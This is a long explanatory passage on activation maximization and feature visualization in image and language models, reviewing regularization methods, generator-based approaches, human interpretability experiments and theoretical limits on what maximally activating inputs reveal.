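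The method can also expose unwanted background in a concept vector, a list of numbers meant to represent something like "boat" inside the network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) generated pictures that maximized the similarity between a layer's activations and such a vector. Vectors from an ordinary classifier produced more water around the boats and more road around the cars than vectors from segmentation, which separates objects from their surroundings.

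Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied activation maximization to a VGG-16 network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The pictures this produced for the classes contained airplane wings, cat ears and deer antlers. When they started from a picture of a deer without large antlers, maximizing the deer class added antlers, while the other deer features looked much like a horse's. They infer that the network may confuse deer without antlers with horses, which anyone could check with photographs.

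Miao and Matveev also trained VGG-16 to classify lung ultrasound scans. The activation maximization picture for COVID-19 emphasized B-lines, the bright vertical streaks that doctors look for, but also the borders of the scan, which have a similar shape. They suggest that the borders could cause some of the network's errors. The picture alone doesn't show whether the borders changed any diagnoses, but rerunning the network on scans with the borders removed would test this.

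### Why the first results look like noise

Without further precautions, the search doesn't produce antlers or wings. It produces what looks like static, and the unit responds to it very strongly.

One reason is that many tiny changes add up. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by 0.0001. Changing all of them by 0.01 would then raise it by about 15, if the effects add. The right direction may differ from one pixel to the next, so the result is a fine, irregular pattern. Photographs rarely contain such patterns, so training did little to determine how the network responds to them. The same problem arises with the unrealistic applicants that Kernel SHAP creates.

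The network's construction also contributes to the noise. *Feature Visualization* points to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighboring ones. Computing gradients back through these layers gives some pixels larger gradients than their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern. If the search runs long enough, the picture shows some of what the unit detects in photographs, but noise still dominates.

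Zhu and Cangelosi used the same kind of search to fool networks. They started from photographs and let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 0.01. After 30 steps, the network ResNet50V2 classified a picture of a ladybug as a monarch butterfly, though it still looked like a ladybug to a person. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and the static from an unrestricted search seems closely related to them.

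Researchers therefore push the search towards pictures that look more like photographs. The information about what photographs look like usually comes from outside the unit under study. Every way of doing this adds something to the picture that a viewer could mistake for a property of the network.

### Penalties and random shifts

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty R from the activation and maximize

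a(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from the average training image. For the two-input unit, the best input is then (3, 4) divided by 2λ. With λ = 2.5, this is (0.6, 0.8), the same as with the length limit. With λ = 5, it is (0.3, 0.4). The penalty changes the contrast but not the pattern, so for a unit this simple it can't remove noise.

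Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels. Some programs blur the picture a little after each step instead, which has a similar effect. Suppose the two inputs are neighboring pixels and the penalty is so strong that they have to be equal. With a maximum length of 1, the results for three different units are:

| Weights | Best input | Activation | Best input when both pixels must be equal | Activation |
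|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.95 |
| (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.95 |
| (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

All three units get the same picture. The third is a simple edge detector, which responds when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, but the smooth picture does not show this. Penalties used in practice are weaker, but *Feature Visualization* also objects that they suppress genuine edges along with the noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties of this kind and got more recognizable pictures than earlier work.

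Random shifts target the noise more precisely. Before each step, the program moves, rotates or resizes the picture slightly, so the picture has to activate the unit in many slightly different positions. Stripes one pixel wide fail to do this, because a shift of one pixel puts every light stripe where a dark one was. The same shift hardly affects a large curve or an eye. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and changes in size of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. This assumes that small movements don't matter. They don't change what most photographs show, but a unit could still depend on exact positions.

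### Searching among frequencies

Any picture is a sum of waves. Coarse waves make up the large areas of light and dark, and fine waves make up the edges and details. Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. A program can search over these waves instead of over pixels and convert the result back into a picture.

*Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that the search doesn't favor the fine ones. It also accounts for the typical relations between colors in the training images. In principle, these changes leave the maxima where they were and affect only how quickly the search moves in each direction. But when there are many local maxima, the speed in each direction affects which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* says it is hard to tell whether the changes only speed up the search or also constrain it.

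Combined with random shifts, this method worked well on the networks of 2017 but less well on later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that a newer network's class pictures had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases, because phases matter more than magnitudes when people recognize objects.

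To compare the methods, they showed the pictures to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a version of ResNet, the classifiers recognized the intended class in 82 to 97% of the MACO pictures, compared with 20 to 64% for the older method. This is good evidence that MACO's pictures look more like the intended class, but weaker evidence that they describe the network correctly, because MACO gives every picture the frequency content of an average photograph.

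Fel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one by one, using the FlexiViT network. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs from real photographs, so lower values mean more natural pictures.

| Search method | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes, random cropping and added noise | 208 | 5.05 |
| Fixed magnitudes and added noise | 299 | 8.18 |
| Fixed magnitudes only | 325 | 11.7 |
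| Older method with random shifts | 259 | 3.22 |
| Older method without random shifts | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, more natural pictures score lower. The attractive pictures in publications are therefore not the inputs that activate a unit most, because someone chose how much activation to give up for a more natural look. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural pictures can hide something important. If a network relies on a spurious pattern that photographs rarely contain, a picture would have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal it.

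Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognizable pictures with repeated patterns. They propose matching the activations the picture produces inside the network to those that real images produce.

### Learned image generators

The most realistic pictures come from a second network. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of another network. The search then changes the code y instead of the pixels and maximizes

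a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where G(y) is the generator's picture and ‖y‖ is the length of the code. Both networks stay frozen. Since the generator can hardly draw static, the search has little opportunity to produce it.

But the generator could draw a beautiful table lamp even if the unit responded only to its outline. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For the first network, they altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces, for the second by swapping the colors, and for the third by blurring. The same generator, used with all three networks, produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and blurred details for the altered classes.

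So the generator doesn't force every picture to look normal. But the test covers large changes that affect a whole class, so it can't show whether a particular lampshade's texture comes from the unit or from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings by picture quality, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

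Newer systems use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generate an image that activates the chosen unit. When the target is a class, it maximizes the logarithm of that class's probability. *Feature Visualization* had suggested that probabilities become a reasonable target once a strong generator keeps the images realistic.

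A prompt can describe only what words can express, and a unit may respond to a texture that has no name. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this objection and steer the diffusion model directly with the activation. They aim to draw pictures with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · a(x)),

where p(x) is how common a picture is among natural images and β sets the influence of the unit. Suppose one picture is 1,000 times as common as another, but the rarer one has an activation that is 5 higher. With β = 1, the method is still about seven times as likely to draw the common picture. With β = 2, it is 22 times as likely to draw the rare one. The formula doesn't remove the outside information, but it does state exactly how much weight that information gets.

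### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond strongly to inputs that people would see as unrelated. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in Inception V1 that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. Because gradient ascent goes to a nearby maximum, a single picture can easily show only one of these kinds of input.

For example, a unit's activation might be the larger of 3x₁ and 2.9x₂, where x₁ measures how much an image resembles a cat's face and x₂ how much it resembles a car. If the vector (x₁, x₂) can have a length of at most 1, a search that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at (1, 0), a pure cat with an activation of 3, while one that starts at (0.6, 0.8) ends at (0, 1), a pure car with an activation of 2.9. A researcher who keeps only the result with the highest activation would report that the unit detects cats.

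Researchers can instead keep the results from several starting points. Random starts may all produce similar images, so one approach starts from photographs that activate the unit but differ from one another. Another runs several searches together and subtracts a penalty from the score when their images become similar. The similarity measure compares how often pairs of channels are active at the same positions, which captures texture and style more than exact layout.

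*Feature Visualization* gives an example in which generating diverse pictures changed the interpretation of a unit. A single picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Real images that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur.

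The penalty can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, including eyes. A researcher therefore still needs to look at photographs, but these have their own bias, according to Zhou and colleagues. If a program collects all photographs above some activation threshold, many may be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can change the apparent meaning of the unit.

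A unit with several meanings may also be the wrong thing to study. A layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons by representing each one as a combination of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a large set of components, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to latents in an image classifier, with the usual penalties and random shifts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does this in an image-generating model, starting from a picture the model produced while the researchers artificially strengthened the latent. The starting picture also adds information, but that information comes from the model under study.

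### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. At every layer, it can update each patch's list with information from all the other patches. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in these lists as equivalent to a channel and combine its values over all patches.

In the first two layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million weights, activation maximization produces pictures of fine dots, lines and stripes. More structured groups appear in layers 3 and 4, and by layer 5 the patterns are complex and cover the whole picture. The pictures for each class are more diffuse than MobileNet's and have no clear outlines. ResNet50V2, a convolutional network with about 26 million weights, produces more coherent shapes and object parts.

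Zhu and Cangelosi see a trend towards more abstract representations in larger models, but their four networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A blurry picture of a ladybug could also come from a poor search rather than a blurry representation in the network. Zhu and Cangelosi say that the search gets harder in large transformers because the gradients become less informative, and Fel and colleagues got more natural-looking pictures from transformers just by changing the search method.

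### Text instead of pictures

Language models pose a different problem because their inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a token slightly, because a point a tenth of the way from "cat" to "car" isn't text.

One common solution, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from research on prompts that get around a model's safety training. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement token would help, tries some of the most promising ones, and keeps the best. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested it on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and found the estimates noisy. Among the replacements tried, higher-ranked ones were barely more likely to help, although they produced most of the largest gains.

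Starting points also mattered. When Cardoso and colleagues ran the search repeatedly from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by about 20% of the highest activation in a large collection of text. Their method, ADAPT, begins by building several groups of prompts token by token and keeps the groups separate while it improves them. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of 486 latents.

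GCG prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words, much like the static in image networks. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a small set of the model's activations is enough to distinguish them from ordinary text.

In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, changing GCG to penalize text that had low probability under the model lowered the activations and didn't make the prompts easier for people to interpret. Finding a strongly activating prompt helped interpretation more, even when the prompt was not fluent.

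Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *ContextBench*. In their tests on 205 latents, a method with such a penalty beat GCG more than nine times out of ten, but a version of the same method usually lost to GCG in Cardoso and colleagues' tests. The difference probably comes largely from the scoring. Graham and colleagues counted only reasonably fluent text, which GCG seldom produces, while Cardoso and colleagues counted all text. Requiring fluency makes sense when looking for inputs that a real user might type.

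Graham and colleagues also found cases where the optimized text corrected an existing description of a latent. For one latent, the strongest examples from a text collection mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but text about famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent had a misleading automatic description. Text that GPT-4o wrote from that description activated the latent only weakly, and the search found that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

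## What people learn from synthetic images

Someone who looks at a unit's synthetic images and decides that it detects fur is predicting that photographs of furry things will activate the unit more than other photographs do. Researchers can test how well people make such predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. By this measure synthetic images are useful, but in most tests ordinary photographs are at least as useful.

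### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a unit of Inception V1 more. From a set of 50,000 photographs, one was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. Participants also saw reference images, usually nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either other photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

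Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. Participants who saw no references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
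| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Every participant answered the same question with both kinds of reference, so the gap between the columns comes from the references. In the first experiment, people made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic images as with photographs. The 82% for synthetic images may be slightly too high, since the second experiment repeated that condition with other units and got 72%. Including laypeople doesn't seem to explain the lower score, because they did about as well as the experts.

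When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and much more often very confident. Some called the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Choosing units that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret made no significant difference, which is some evidence that published pictures aren't highly unrepresentative.

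Participants can sometimes choose the right photograph by matching colors or textures, without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when people chose correctly.

### Feathers or birds

Photographs have an advantage in this test that has little to do with how well they explain the unit. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most will nearly all show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky as well as feathers. The correct test photograph probably shows a bird too, and the other might show a truck. A participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects beaks will still choose the bird. A synthetic image containing only feathers would show more accurately what the unit responds to, but it would hardly improve participants' scores.

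Borowski and colleagues reply to a version of this objection by arguing that explanations mainly have to cover how units behave on natural inputs, so photographs are the right test. That seems fair if the goal is to predict which photographs activate a unit. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if the feathers were missing. Supporters of synthetic images claim an advantage in this case, because the search should add only what raises the activation.

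Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a bird, for example, both copies show the same bird, so recognizing it no longer helps, and someone who thinks the unit responds to beaks may well choose the wrong copy.

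The main experiment had 250 online participants, 50 for each kind of reference.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |

People answered correctly 60% of the time without reference images, and 67% of the time with either synthetic images or photographs. They presumably reached 60% without references by assuming that the main object matters. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, without any information about the unit.

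The experiment found no sign that synthetic images are better at separating causes from coincidences, but I would hesitate to conclude that they can't do it. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that affected the unit most, which nearly shows the answer, yet they helped no more than the other references. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. Perhaps the test is too hard for better references to make much difference. A large square can also cover an eye and most of a face at once, so it can't test the finer distinctions that synthetic images are supposed to reveal. A claim that synthetic images reveal causes would still need evidence from another test.

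### Newer methods

Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test for MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in the picture. Their 174 participants judged class scores from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People did significantly better with MACO's pictures than with those from the older method, which didn't help significantly more than having no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict. No group saw photographs as references, so we can't tell from this study whether MACO's pictures now help people as much as photographs do.

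The same gap affects the tests of VITAL, the 2025 method that matches activations to those of real images. Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people a covered-photograph test with nine randomly chosen inner units of ResNet50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL (120 of 126 answers), 89% with MACO (112) and 87% with the older method (110), so VITAL led MACO by eight answers. All three scores are far above the 67% from 2021, which suggests that these trials were easier.

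For an inner unit, VITAL builds its picture from the activation patterns of the photograph patches that activate the unit most. An alternative is to show people the patches themselves. Without a comparison of the two, it is unclear whether people learn anything from the synthetic picture that they wouldn't learn from the patches.

In a separate study, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe pictures of classes in their own words. Descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class names than those of the other methods' pictures. This is a stricter test than rating a picture next to its label, because seeing the label influences what people see in the picture.

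In 2026, Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate pictures for 100 sparse-autoencoder latents, without telling them which method had produced each set. Their diffusion-based method got the highest ratings for clarity, ahead of MACO. But the raters didn't predict any activations, and pictures with a clear theme can still misdescribe the latent.

### Nine networks

Networks larger than Inception V1, which dates from 2014, might have units that are easier to understand, for example because they have room to give each pattern its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses,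 of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks did better than Inception V1. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried both. The researchers did not test synthetic images on the two vision transformers because they found no convincing way to make the images for those networks.

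Synthetic images helped people significantly more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with the ordinary version. This makes sense if the static in images from unrestricted searches is related to adversarial examples. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had understood a synthetic image correctly. With photographs, confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this was true of two networks at most. Researchers should therefore check their interpretation of a synthetic image even when they feel sure of it.

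### Scoring units without people

Testing every unit of Inception V1 on people this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a program trained on human judgments of similarity to measure how similar two images look.

Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the photographs that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and E⁺ and E⁻ the corresponding sets of references. If s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

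p = g(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]), where g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.35, and with α = 6 the probability is 0.89. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

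The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. The second figure is close to the highest possible, because each unit's human result is based on only about 30 answers. The researchers also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, then tested 236 people on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

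They then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception V1 had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). During the training of one ResNet-50, the score jumped in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple patterns, such as colors, and later replace them with patterns that are harder to recognize.

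A high score doesn't mean a unit has learned anything useful. The ResNet-50 scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to color. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also warn that developers could optimize networks for the score without making them easier to understand.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses other automated measures, including how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they have several distinct themes. It compares these measures with people's judgments.

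For language models, one AI model typically writes a description of a latent and another uses it to predict where the latent is active. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a newer version of this test costs about 150 times less than the 2023 original. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found shortcuts in the test data that can inflate the scores. A score means little unless we know what is possible without the explanation. In the covered-photograph test, for example, people achieved 60% without references.

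### Photographs with ordinary activations

Nearly all these tests use extreme cases. In the nine-network study, the strongly activating test photographs ranked between 181st and 200th for their unit, out of more than a million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested less extreme photographs for two networks, keeping the same references. When the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning that about 1% of photographs activated the unit more, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with photographic ones. With photographic references, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test synthetic references at those levels.

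The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one pattern at the extreme and to another at lower activations. The researchers looked at the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme photographs. That makes such a split less likely, though a smooth curve can still contain a mixture of patterns.

Most photographs produce activations well below a unit's 99th percentile, and the later layers use those activations too. A person who can identify the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea what it contributes to an ordinary prediction.

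Synthetic images are even further from the ordinary range. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. When they stopped the search at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable.

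## Whether a network treats synthetic images like photographs

Researchers use synthetic images to explain how a network processes photographs. A good synthetic image of a cat should therefore activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as cat photographs do, including any that respond to paws. But a synthetic image that activates a unit ten times as strongly as any photograph may do so through an unusual set of earlier units. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in the earlier layers of Inception V1. In most of the network, the synthetic images did not activate roughly the same units as the photographs.

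### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization* to maximize the class score. They ran these images through the network, along with photographs of the same classes, and left out photographs that it misclassified. They listed all the activations for each image in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.

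To compare two images, they calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Let r_same be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and r_syn the average between synthetic images and photographs of their class. The score for the layer is

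(r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.40 in some layer, photographs of a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and a synthetic cat and a cat photograph at 0.32. The score is then 0.2. The raw correlation of 0.32 would overstate the similarity, because even unrelated photographs have things in common, such as a blue sky.

The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and comparing two images there took about a third of a second. Comparing all the photographs in all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the check uses ten classes and only a sample of the possible pairs.

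The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza did. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The late rise is not very reassuring, because the search selected these images for their class scores. The network computes those scores at the very end, so the layers just before that would probably show some resemblance however the images achieved them. Low similarity in the first few layers doesn't matter much either, since a cat in strange colors can still have a cat's face. Low similarity in the middle layers is the real problem. *Feature Visualization* describes some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a picture that explains how the network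 recognizes cats should match cat photographs there.

### Why the check uses class scores

Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because each of its units corresponds to a class, so they knew which photographs to use for comparison. For a unit in the middle of the network, they would first have had to decide what it detects, which is what the synthetic image is supposed to reveal.

The result is limited to class pictures made with one method for one network. Researchers often want to understand inner units, but the check doesn't test pictures of those units. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

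A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed simply because they were unlike the training data. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which networks are 10 to 15% less accurate, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each set still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs.

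This shows that the network processes unfamiliar photographs consistently, but not that it processes them like familiar ones, because the comparison was between unfamiliar photographs. Comparing ImageNet-V2 cats with ImageNet cats would have been a more direct test. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

The conclusion that synthetic images do not explain how networks process photographs may be slightly too strong. Two cat photographs resemble each other partly because of backgrounds such as sofas and lawns, and because each usually shows one cat. A synthetic image that contained only what raises the cat score, repeated across the picture, would be less similar to a cat photograph because it lacks the sofa. But its fur and paws should still make it somewhat similar, so the missing background and the repetition probably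 can't explain similarity scores near 0 in so many layers.

### Images that pass

Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. Suppose almost all photographs of cows in the training data show them on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. An image of grass alone would show more accurately what the unit responds to, but would probably get a lower score.

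They recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) contains the activations in one of the earlier layers. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

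Averaged over all layers, conventional synthetic images again scored low on similarity to photographs. The altered photographs resembled other photographs of the class even more than those resembled each other. This is partly a result of the method, which starts from a photograph and penalizes changes in the inner activations. Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional synthetic ones. It is more surprising that their similarity exceeded that between real photographs, but strengthening a class's typical features may just move an image closer to the class average.

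The method can still mislead. When the researchers used it to raise the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the image changed substantially, even though the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. They therefore recommend using an attribution map to hide changes in areas that didn't contribute to the original score.

None of the 2025 and 2026 methods described earlier appears to have gone through the full check. VITAL came closest. Görgün and colleagues tested it on five dog breeds in the layer just before the class scores. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. Images from the method in *Feature Visualization* all landed at one point away from the photographs, while VITAL's landed inside the right clusters. But VITAL matches its images' inner activations to those of photographs, so it has the same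 built-in advantage as *Feature Accentuation*. Testing one late layer also doesn't show how the middle of the network treats the images.

Görgün and colleagues also had networks classify the synthetic images made from them. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 21% of the images from the older method, 29% of MACO's and 99.9% of VITAL's. The first two figures are low for images optimized for that class. Optimization can raise another class's score even more than the intended one's, and Görgün and colleagues suspect that irrelevant details in the images misled the network. The settings probably matter too, since other classifiers had recognized most of MACO's images in tests by Fel and colleagues.

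### Two units with the same best image

Even a perfect search finds only the input where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose a measures how much fur an image shows and b how clearly it shows eyes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Two units respond to them as follows:

f = 0.5a + 0.5b and g = 0.9a + 0.1b.

| Image | a | b | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fur, no eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
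| Eyes only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fur and eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). A researcher with perfect synthetic images of both extremes and the exact activations still could not tell which unit was which. Yet fur without eyes activates g almost fully and f only halfway.

Attributions distinguish these two units. If we explain the image with fur and eyes against a baseline with neither, each feature's Shapley value equals its weight. Fur and eyes get 0.5 each for f, but 0.9 and 0.1 for g. Anyone who knows that the units are linear can reconstruct both functions from these numbers. For more flexible models, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what we can infer from attributions.

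The best input revealed the weights of the earlier unit, 3x₁ + 4x₂, because that search limited the length of the whole input. With a length limit of 1, the best inputs for f and g would also differ, at about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.99, 0.11). Here each value has its own upper limit, as each pixel does in an image, so the search raises both values to their limits. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty can likewise make the best input informative for linear functions, but units deep in a network are rarely linear.

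Drawing many images instead of only the best one also helps. If every combination of a and b is equally common and β, the weight on the unit's activation, is 5, Zhou and colleagues' sampling formula gives average (a, b) values of (0.69, 0.69) for f and (0.79, 0.54) for g. The images for g would vary widely in how clearly they showed eyes, which would suggest that eyes matter little to g.

### When the extremes are enough

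Geirhos and colleagues consider a user who has the results of an ideal search: the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and both activations. The user can predict the activation for any other input by guessing halfway between the two extremes, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general.

Their proof uses pairs of functions like these, with one input x between 0 and 1:

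f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while the second has already reached 1 by then. Any prediction at x = 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and we can't tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both functions are simple enough for a network with a single hidden neuron to compute.

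| What we know about the function | Can we predict other values? | Can we tell which extreme they are closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No |
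| It is no steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no general guarantee. Someone can still be right about a particular unit.

Knowing that training produced the function doesn't help, because each function in the proof is the best fit to some dataset. Convexity helps a little because it rules out f₂. It still allows both f₁ and the straight line x, which differ by 0.5 at the midpoint, so the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter.

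A tighter limit on steepness helps more. With a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, a limit of 1 allows only the straight line. A limit of 1.2 keeps the value at the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.6. A limit of 2 allows both f₁ and f₂, so the guarantee no longer holds.

For linear functions of two inputs, the paper uses the pair x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both reach 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The fur and eyes example disproves the proof's claim that a function with its minimum at (0, 0) can be recovered exactly. With this error corrected, the guarantees hold in even fewer cases.

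### How often trained units behave this way

These are worst cases, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces them. People who use synthetic images to choose between two photographs do better than chance, so many real units must be easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues reply that those tests used photographs with extreme activations, and that nobody knows in advance for which units the synthetic images will be misleading.

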